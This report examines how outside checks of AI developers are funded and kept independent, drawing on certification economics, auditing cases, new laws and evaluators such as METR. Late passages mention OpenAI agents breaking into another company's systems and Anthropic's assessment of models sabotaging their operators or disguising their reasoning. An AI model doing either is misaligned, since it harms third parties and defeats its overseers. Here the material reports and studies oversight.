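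The five developers in the earlier example have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and customers will pay an amount equal to the score they expect. Suppose the certifier publishes full scores for a fee of 30.

- The developers with 60, 80 and 100 pay for certification.
- Customers know that the other two average 30, so that is what an uncertified developer earns.
- The developer with 60 earns 60 minus the fee, which is also 30, so it is only just willing to pay.
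- The certifier collects 90, and no other fee for full scores would earn it more.

Now suppose the certifier charges 40 and publishes only the word "examined". If all five developers buy the stamp, customers learn nothing from it and pay each developer the average of 60, which leaves 20 after the fee. A developer without the stamp would also get 20 if customers assumed the worst of it, so all five pay and the certifier collects 200. The certifier earns more than under full disclosure, where the best developers kept most of the value of their high scores, because it now charges every developer for avoiding suspicion.

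The stamp is useless to customers, and when developers can choose how careful to be, it also gives them no financial reason to take more care, because raising a score from 20 to 100 would earn nothing extra. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found a better outcome when sellers choose their quality. The certifier then gains by rewarding some quality, because better goods leave more value for it to take in fees. Quality is higher than it would be without a certifier, but lower than it would be if buyers could see it for themselves.

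Competition changes the first result. If a second certifier offers to publish full scores for 30, the developer with 100 can earn 70 instead of 20 by switching. That lowers the average among those who keep the stamp, so the developer with 80 leaves next, and soon nobody will pay 40 for the word "examined". Competition between the certifiers then lowers the fee for real information. But the argument assumes that certifiers tell the truth and that customers understand which certificate reveals more.

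*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2005) drops the assumption that certifiers are honest. A seller with a bad product can offer the certifier a bribe, and the certifier will refuse only if its future business is worth more than the bribe. Suppose a false verdict of "safe" would save a developer $50 million, so that it could offer the checker nearly that much. The checker has four clients, makes a profit of $500,000 a year on each, and would lose them all if anyone discovered the lie. At an interest rate of 10%, that future income is worth $20 million today, which is less than the developer could offer. With ten clients, or a profit of $1.25 million on each of the four, the income would be worth $50 million, and the checker would do better to refuse. If outsiders would discover only one lie in five, the income would have to be worth $250 million for the checker to refuse.

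Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high prices, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge, and that it tends towards a single large certifier. This conflicts with Lizzeri's result, because the competition that forces certifiers to reveal more also reduces the profits that keep them honest. A market for AI checks could have too few checkers, who reveal too little, or too many, who earn too little to stay honest, and the theory does not give the right number.

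In practice, the model's bribe usually takes the form of continued access to the company rather than cash. Rif Saurous, who works for the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

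The March 2026 preprint *AI as a Credence Good* describes another obstacle, that only some users understand even a truthful certificate. The better product in its model makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to supply, so it needs enough buyers who will pay extra for it.

A calculation with illustrative numbers, not the preprint's, shows why that matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers who would each gain $20,000 from the better system, and building and certifying it costs an extra $6 million. The total gain is $20 million, so the company ought to build it. But only customers who understand the certificate will pay more. If 200 of them do, the company collects an extra $4 million, which is less than the added cost, so it builds the worse system. It would need 300 such customers to cover the extra cost.

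The preprint compares three remedies. A standardised certificate that more people understand increases the number of customers who reward quality. Liability makes the worse product more expensive to sell, so fewer informed customers are needed. A minimum standard works directly, but the preprint describes it as blunt, presumably because it also takes the quicker, cheaper product away from people who would be content with it. The model covers a single period, so it leaves out reputation. Its certificates are always truthful, so it also leaves out the capture problem that Strausz studied. The model is most useful as a warning that more checks will achieve little if customers can't understand the results.

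### Who already wants accurate checks

There is some reason for optimism, because private demand for honest checking exists in other industries and sometimes creates lasting institutions. The best example is probably UL, the American product-testing organisation whose mark appears on electrical goods. It began in Chicago in 1894 as a laboratory supported by fire insurers. Insurers paid when faulty wiring burned a building down, so they wanted to know about bad products as well as good ones. Manufacturers later paid for the tests because shops, building inspectors and insurers looked for the mark.

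Electrical fires were common and investigators could often trace them to a cause, so insurers could find out whether products with UL's mark caused fewer fires. A typical claim was also well within an insurer's means. An AI catastrophe may have no precedent, and the damage could far exceed the limit of any policy. An insurer whose exposure stops at $500 million has no financial reason to care whether the harm is $1 billion or $100 billion.

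Insurers are still interested in AI, but Freedman and Hadfield argue that they cannot develop a proper market for catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted outside basis for judging it. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, and Hadfield developed the academic idea behind it, so both are advocates for the solution they describe. Brundage and colleagues point out a different problem: insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay anyone to measure it. Their paper urges governments to settle these requests quickly and to require cover for AI risks in their own contracts with developers. Staff of UL Solutions and of an AI insurance company co-wrote the paper, and they might expect to sell some of the services it recommends.

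Large buyers are another source of demand, and a government buyer has a reason to consider people other than itself. In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to propose certifications for companies selling AI to the state. Companies would attest to their own policies and explain them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), so a "certification" here is a company's statement about itself. The law firm Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* lists the subjects as illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. These matter, but the list leaves out help with weapons and attacks on computer systems. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require outside audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health care and defence.

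### What the law requires

Where the market demands too little checking, legislators can require it by law or reward developers that volunteer for it. California has so far done more to regulate auditors than to require audits. Its SB 53, which took effect in 2026, lets large developers design their own safety practices, makes them publish the results, and gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this combines flexibility with independent accountability, and notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315).

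Accounts of a second California bill, SB 813, contradict each other. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says the bill would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards, and that it failed. But the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), taken from the official record, shows that the governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026 and that it is now chapter 179 of that year's statutes. The enacted version does not protect developers from lawsuits, which may explain some of the confusion.

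Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one, and it rewards those that do only modestly. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to the case but does not decide it. This comes close to rewarding developers just for being examined, as in Lizzeri's model, although a court that hears about the audit will presumably ask what the auditor found. The verifiers must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their standards, methods and funding, but they need not report what they found at any particular company.

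A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 1 January 2029, anyone auditing compliance with state AI law must register. Each audit report must state its results, its limitations and the steps needed to correct any deficiencies. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both bills, while the software industry's trade association opposed them, arguing that a California-only regime would add to regulatory fragmentation.

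Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom used *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026) to bring the main deadlines forward. The agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and set up the register by 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked in the order for advice on mandatory checks, and the resulting report appeared on 16 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the report recommends that licensed verifiers assess large developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. These recommendations don't bind anyone until the legislature acts.

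Connecticut has also taken a voluntary approach. AI Frontiers reports that its 2026 law, SB 5, sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification by these verifiers would strengthen a company's position in court but not make it immune.

The European Union comes closer to requiring outside checks. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose a systemic risk. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The supply of evaluators therefore matters a great deal,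 because a shortage can excuse developers from outside evaluation.

The strongest American proposal is the federal FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes two levels of duty. Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would undergo an annual independent compliance audit and publish a redacted report. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment. The verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which goes well beyond checking that the company followed its own rules.

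The bill has not become law and may change a great deal. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident reporting requirements. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version may require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may proceed without her Republican co-author.

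On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), and no court can enforce it.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Outside check | Dates |
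|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under a binding law | Independent evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Published in 2025 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | None required; rules for those who perform audits | Criteria by May 2027, register by December 2027, ban on unregistered auditors from 2029 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Law | Voluntary certification by up to five approved verifiers | Enacted in spring 2026 |
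| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Annual audit for large developers; a permanent verifier for the largest | None set |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | External auditor | Signed in September 2026 |

### How much the mandates leave undone

A legal duty solves the problem of customers waiting for each other to pay, because the developer has to buy the check even if no customer asks for it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, annual compliance audits of the large developers would happen without outside money, and anyone could read the redacted reports. A donor who paid for the same audits would mostly be saving the companies money. Who should pay the auditors and whether the companies should choose them are separate questions.

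The mandates would leave other work undone. The audits that California regulates cover only the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and a developer can follow its own safety framework while its model does something dangerous that the framework doesn't address. None of the American measures would produce a comparison of developers on the same test. The FRONTIER Act provides for an annual report by Congress's auditing agency, but the report would be about the market for verifiers and their independence from the industry, not the safety of the developers.

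Mandates would also increase the need for good methods and trained people without funding either. A law can require every large developer to have an audit by a certain date, but if there are too few competent auditors by then, companies will get quick audits or, under the European code, possibly none. Brundage and colleagues list growing the supply of auditors without lowering quality among their most urgent challenges. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are. California's advisers proposed a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, which would make audits slightly more expensive, but CalMatters reports that the money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud computing service.

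Donors could fill these gaps, but so could governments, which usually pay for public goods out of taxes. The British and American government institutes already test models before release. However, their budgets and priorities depend on politics, as does every requirement in the table that is not yet in force.

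## Who can pay a checker without influencing the result?

Whoever pays for a check gains some influence over the checker. In most industries, the company being checked pays, chooses the checker, and decides whether to hire it again. This arrangement, called "auditee pays", gives a checker a reason not to upset its client, even if nobody mentions it. It also lets careless checkers take work from careful ones. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor with a commercial interest in the matter calls for rules to stop this.

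Companies can also shop for a lenient checker, which distorts the result even when every checker is honest. In the earlier invented example, the independent checker confirmed 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and its approval left an outsider 92% confident in a claim. Suppose a developer can approach three such checkers in turn, publish the first favourable verdict and keep any others private. If the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, a false claim gets a pass 49% of the time, and a published pass justifies only 83% confidence. Outsiders who don't know about the earlier attempts will still be 92% confident.

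An auditor that sells its client other services has more to lose by challenging that client's accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in outside partnerships. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. According to an internal memo that came out during the congressional investigation, Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it.

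*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) concludes from Enron that financial dependence undermines oversight, and adds that research on auditing shows a systematic bias towards management. The research on consulting fees is less consistent. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought a lot of non-audit services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between those fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors,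 but the company still pays the auditor.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on what happens when the audited party pays the auditor comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit regular environmental audits to its regulator, and each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative at 473 plants, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system, and the rest hired auditors as before.

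The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one and an auditor could not win more work by pleasing a plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits were called back-checks.
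- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in factory smoke. Back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many of them had made the numbers up. If every plant that failed its audit was over the limit, a pass raised the chance that a plant was within the limit only from 41% to 44%.

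Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The difference also appeared in the reports of auditors who worked under both systems at the same time, so it was not simply the result of replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers then measured emissions independently of the audits. Plants in the new system had reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average improvement relative to how widely emissions vary between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which an accurate report would reveal.

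The experiment is unusually strong evidence that payment and selection matter, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It cannot show how much each change contributed, since those plants got all the changes at once. The back-checks may account for much of the effect, and they would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same instrument can expect similar readings, but two evaluators can disagree about whether a model can help with a cyberattack because they wrote different prompts. A mismatch between evaluators would therefore be weak evidence of dishonesty. The plants also had a legal duty to admit the auditors, which no American AI developer currently has.

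### What happened when credit ratings changed hands

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades through subscriptions. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard and Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between those dates to study the effect, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same 797 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

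While investors still paid Standard and Poor's, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. Once issuers paid both agencies, the difference disappeared. Standard and Poor's raised its ratings only for bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality, where an agency had most to gain from generous ratings. Companies that pay an agency may also give it more information and so earn better ratings, but it is hard to see why that would help mainly the bonds with large fees.

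More competition does not seem to have helped. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. This is more consistent with Strausz's argument that certifiers need healthy profits to stay honest than with Lizzeri's argument that competition forces them to reveal more.

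There is also some evidence that banks shopped for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when they could ask several agencies for a preliminary view of a complicated mortgage security and hire the most favourable one. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later. We would expect this if the other agencies had offered lower ratings, although securities with one rating may have differed in other ways too.

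### Access works like a fee

Refusing a developer's money doesn't remove the "soft pressure" that a METR employee described to California senators, because the checker still needs access to unreleased models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the developer Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. The same is true of every evaluator whose access depends on an agreement rather than a law.

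Access also comes with conditions on publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its contracts, which require outside assessors to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and accuracy. The contracts treat unreleased models, and anything an assessor discovers by using them, as confidential, so OpenAI can block a finding it dislikes.

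METR has reported mild examples of developers using this power. When it reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open model, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between a draft paper and the published version, saying that drafts are confidential. METR complied, disclosed the change, and said its conclusions had not changed (METR, 2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of several developers, each participant approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

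Disclosing edits is much better than hiding them. But readers still can't see what an evaluator left out of its first draft to avoid an objection, or which questions it decided not to ask.

A developer's own employees can face pressure too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may now be more careful about talking to evaluators.

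An evaluator's staff may also want to work for the companies they assess. Evaluators need people who could get jobs at developers, which pay far more, and staff who hope for an offer have a personal reason to soften their criticism. Refusing a developer's fees makes this worse if the evaluator then can't pay competitive salaries.

### Five possible payers

Proposals for AI differ in who selects the checker, who pays and who can end the arrangement.

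| Source of money | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's administrators | Developers jointly | The fund, or a developer that withdraws money or access |
| Insurance | The insurer, though the developer picks the insurer | The developer, through its premiums | Either side, when the policy ends |
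| Government | A public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Politicians, or a developer if testing is voluntary |
| Philanthropy | The donor, or the checker itself | Donors | Donors, or a developer that withdraws access |

Developer fees are the easiest funding to arrange, but they give the developer control on all three points. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced the best-known example. Accenture, a consulting company, will supply embedded evaluators, who are outside checkers working inside a developer with access to its staff, tools and records. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding such work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but thinks the money should come from pooled or government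 sources in the long term.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators should, at a minimum, not have AI companies as owners, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. The Accenture arrangement appears to break the second condition because the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An unwelcome finding could therefore cost another part of Accenture money. Andersen had much the same problem with its consulting work.

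OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment ever depends on the result. This rules out the most direct kind of influence, but Andersen's audit fee didn't depend on the result either, and the risk of losing the next year's fee still threatened its independence.

The White House Accord has the same weakness because it neither names the external auditors nor sets standards for what they must test, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises a separate OpenAI proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators subject to rules on financial independence. But AI Frontiers points out that developers would typically still choose and pay their own verifiers under the licensing laws and bills described earlier. A licence lets a regulator punish bad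 checkers, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed one.

A pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat system. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, so that the fund grows with the industry. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund and select and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate away from each company after a set period.

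The fund would break the link between one developer and its checker, but it would still depend on developers as a group. They could all prefer lenient assessors, and if contributions are voluntary, any developer that dislikes a finding can stop paying. Rules that make contributions compulsory and limit the industry to a minority of board seats could reduce both problems. Assigning assessors at random would also help, though less so while few organisations can do the work. The proposal also calls for a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and for penalties on companies that retaliate, which a voluntary fund would have no power to impose.

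### Would insurers check more carefully?

An essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. Developers would need cover before they could operate, and insurers would assess the risk with their own capital at stake, whereas a rating agency loses only its reputation when it gives a bad bond a good grade.

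In another essay, LawAI adds an argument from fire insurance. A fireproof house also protects the neighbours, but its owner gains nothing from protecting them and so spends too little on fireproofing. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house that doesn't burn, so it has a reason to pay for prevention. An insurer that covered many businesses using the same AI model would have a similar reason.

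Oxford Law Blogs (2025) described a variant that makes developers share liability for one another's disasters. Developers would then have a reason to watch each other, and might set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, as many of the largest American law firms have. Each member would want strict checks on its competitors but would have good reasons to keep its own secrets from them, so the mutual would still need outside checkers.

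The main objection to relying on insurers is that mistakes about rare disasters take a long time to show. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $10 million a year for a policy that would pay $500 million. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, the expected cost is $5 million a year and the policy makes money. If the developer is careless and the chance is really 4%, the expected cost is $20 million a year, but the insurer would still have about a two-in-three chance of going ten years without a claim. An insurer that skipped the checks would probably look well run for a decade, and would win customers from insurers that charged more because they had done the checks.

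Before 2008, American International Group, one of the world's largest insurers, sold protection on mortgage securities with its own money at stake. It collected fees for years and misjudged the risk so badly that the US government had to rescue it.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it. AI insurers have the same difficulty because they can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls customers describe exist. Compulsory insurance would create a buyer of checks with some interest in accurate results, but each policy would still have a coverage limit, and the insurer would still need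 access to the developer's evidence.

### Why public money is not automatically independent

A government agency can select and pay a checker and, if the law allows, force a developer to give it access. No other payer in the table can force access. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

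Bank supervision also shows how a public body can depend on the companies it checks. The US Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees on the savings banks it oversaw. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched from its previous regulator to the thrift office by changing its legal form. Countrywide was close to failure within a year, and Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the office. Levies on an industry are a sensible way to fund its supervision, as long as the companies can't choose among supervisors that compete for the money.

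Governments also have a stake in the results, because they want their national AI industry to succeed and may be large customers of the companies they test. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, had been reporting informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the centre's independence. The president had said in September that he would never "stifle" AI. Even if no one altered a test result, a centre whose staff answer to politicians will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses those politicians. A fixed term for the centre's director and a duty to publish findings would help, but Congress could change both.

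### What evaluators accept now

Nonprofit evaluators have mostly had to write their own funding rules. Among the better-known evaluators, METR has the strictest. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

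METR's funding rules have tightened over time. In an earlier fundraising comment, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts came to less than half its funding. The same comment listed free use of the companies' models as a conflicting incentive, but METR still accepts it. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use.

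Free tokens from developers are worth real money, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that withdrew them would disrupt that other work as well as the evaluation of its own models. But if METR paid for the tokens, donors' money would go to the developers, and METR would still depend on them for something more important, access to unreleased models. Perhaps the best answer would be for every developer to make a standing commitment to supply a fixed amount of tokens to any qualified evaluator, so that no evaluator has to ask for a favour.

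Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, takes the opposite view on fees. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price until the field develops a better mechanism. Apollo refuses work if payment depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. It also takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company concerned. These rules address bribes and shareholdings, but not the hope of another contract, which the Gujarat auditors also had.

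Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI and builds difficult tests for models, relies mainly on donations but has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Before taking a project, it asks whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant so that donors don't subsidise companies. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly, when it expects its work to matter most. These shares give it a small financial stake in the industry it measures.

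OpenAI funded Epoch's development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, and later said it should have been more open. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, but the late disclosure gave people a reason to doubt the score. Epoch now lists the project on its website.

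The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, also has a shared standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. AEF-1 requires disclosure of whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or its competitors, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's best example is a METR assessment of Anthropic from November 2026, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job although the form correctly listed no evaluator as working there. METR disclosed the talks in its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but the standard didn't require it to.

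Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire, an AI research company, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, and the standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and the investment is probably harmless. But a competitor that did control an evaluator could want a harsh verdict as much as the developer wants a favorable one.

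### When donors have interests

A checker funded by donations doesn't depend on its client for money, but its donors can also have a stake in the result. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, and the charities support evaluators whose staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies. He accepts that individuals may mean well, but argues that the public will judge the structure.

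Much of the argument concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to work on AI risk. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes estimated that the Anthropic stake he and his wife moved into a nonprofit was up to 0.8% of the company, which could make it worth more than $7 billion. The writer Kevin Bass claimed that this money supports METR through Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and Coefficient Giving, which advises donors and makes grants. Protos did not verify the claim. METR's published list of supporters names neither organisation, but it is incomplete and includes funds that pool money from many donors.

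Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving said that his organisation had not received the shares. Those are fair answers to an accusation of greed, but the foundation can still have a financial interest. If a damaging report cut the value of a $7 billion stake by 1%, the foundation would have $70 million less to give away. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers the relationships and personal investments of its staff, but the public summary doesn't mention what the organisation's funders own.

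METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn has also long warned about the dangers of AI, so it isn't obvious which result he would prefer.

That uncertainty is common among these donors. Many of them belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many people in the movement think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. A donor with that belief might welcome alarming findings, while reassuring ones would benefit the donor's investments. The two biases do not necessarily cancel out. The donors' beliefs probably matter most in the choice of questions, because an evaluator whose donors fear loss of control will study that before fraud or discrimination.

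Curi (2026), in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies, and that critics had singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

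METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at developers are well suited to evaluating models. Their expertise is a good reason to hire them, since nobody else understands the systems as well, but it doesn't settle who should work on which assessment. METR disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to step aside from an audit.

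Under METR's own policy, staff should write down the full details of a possible conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This is a sensible test, but its weakness is that staff have to guess the outsider's answer.

Some evidence suggests that donors' beliefs don't dictate METR's results. One of its best-known experiments, which METR's *Why donate?* still advertises to potential supporters, found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them. People who expect AI to transform the world quickly would probably not have wanted that result. One example can't rule out bias elsewhere, especially in assessments that rely more on judgement than on measurement.

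METR's main protection is to raise money from many independent donors, so that it can afford to lose any one of them. This works less well when the donors are alike, because twenty donors who know one another and share the same views could all object to the same finding. Donors can also reduce their own influence by committing money for several years, letting the evaluator choose its assessments and publishing their holdings in AI companies. None of these measures would give the evaluator a right of access to a developer that wants to keep it out.

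## What have outside checks of AI developers found?

Since 2025, outside checkers have examined the leading developers in some detail. They have usually agreed with the developer's main conclusion but found faults in the evidence for it, and the developers have corrected many of those faults. Few of the checks tested a claim using the checker's own method, and nearly all depended on access that the developer could withdraw.

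### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage claims

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that its models would act against their operators' intentions in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was very low at the time, though not fully negligible. The company wrote it as practice for obligations it might later take on. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one by another team inside the company and one by METR.

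METR's review ran from 20 August to 28 October. Its staff read the unredacted report and the internal team's draft review. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument relied on, such as that the company had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. The check was confirmatory, as METR mainly examined Anthropic's evidence and did not run new tests on the models.

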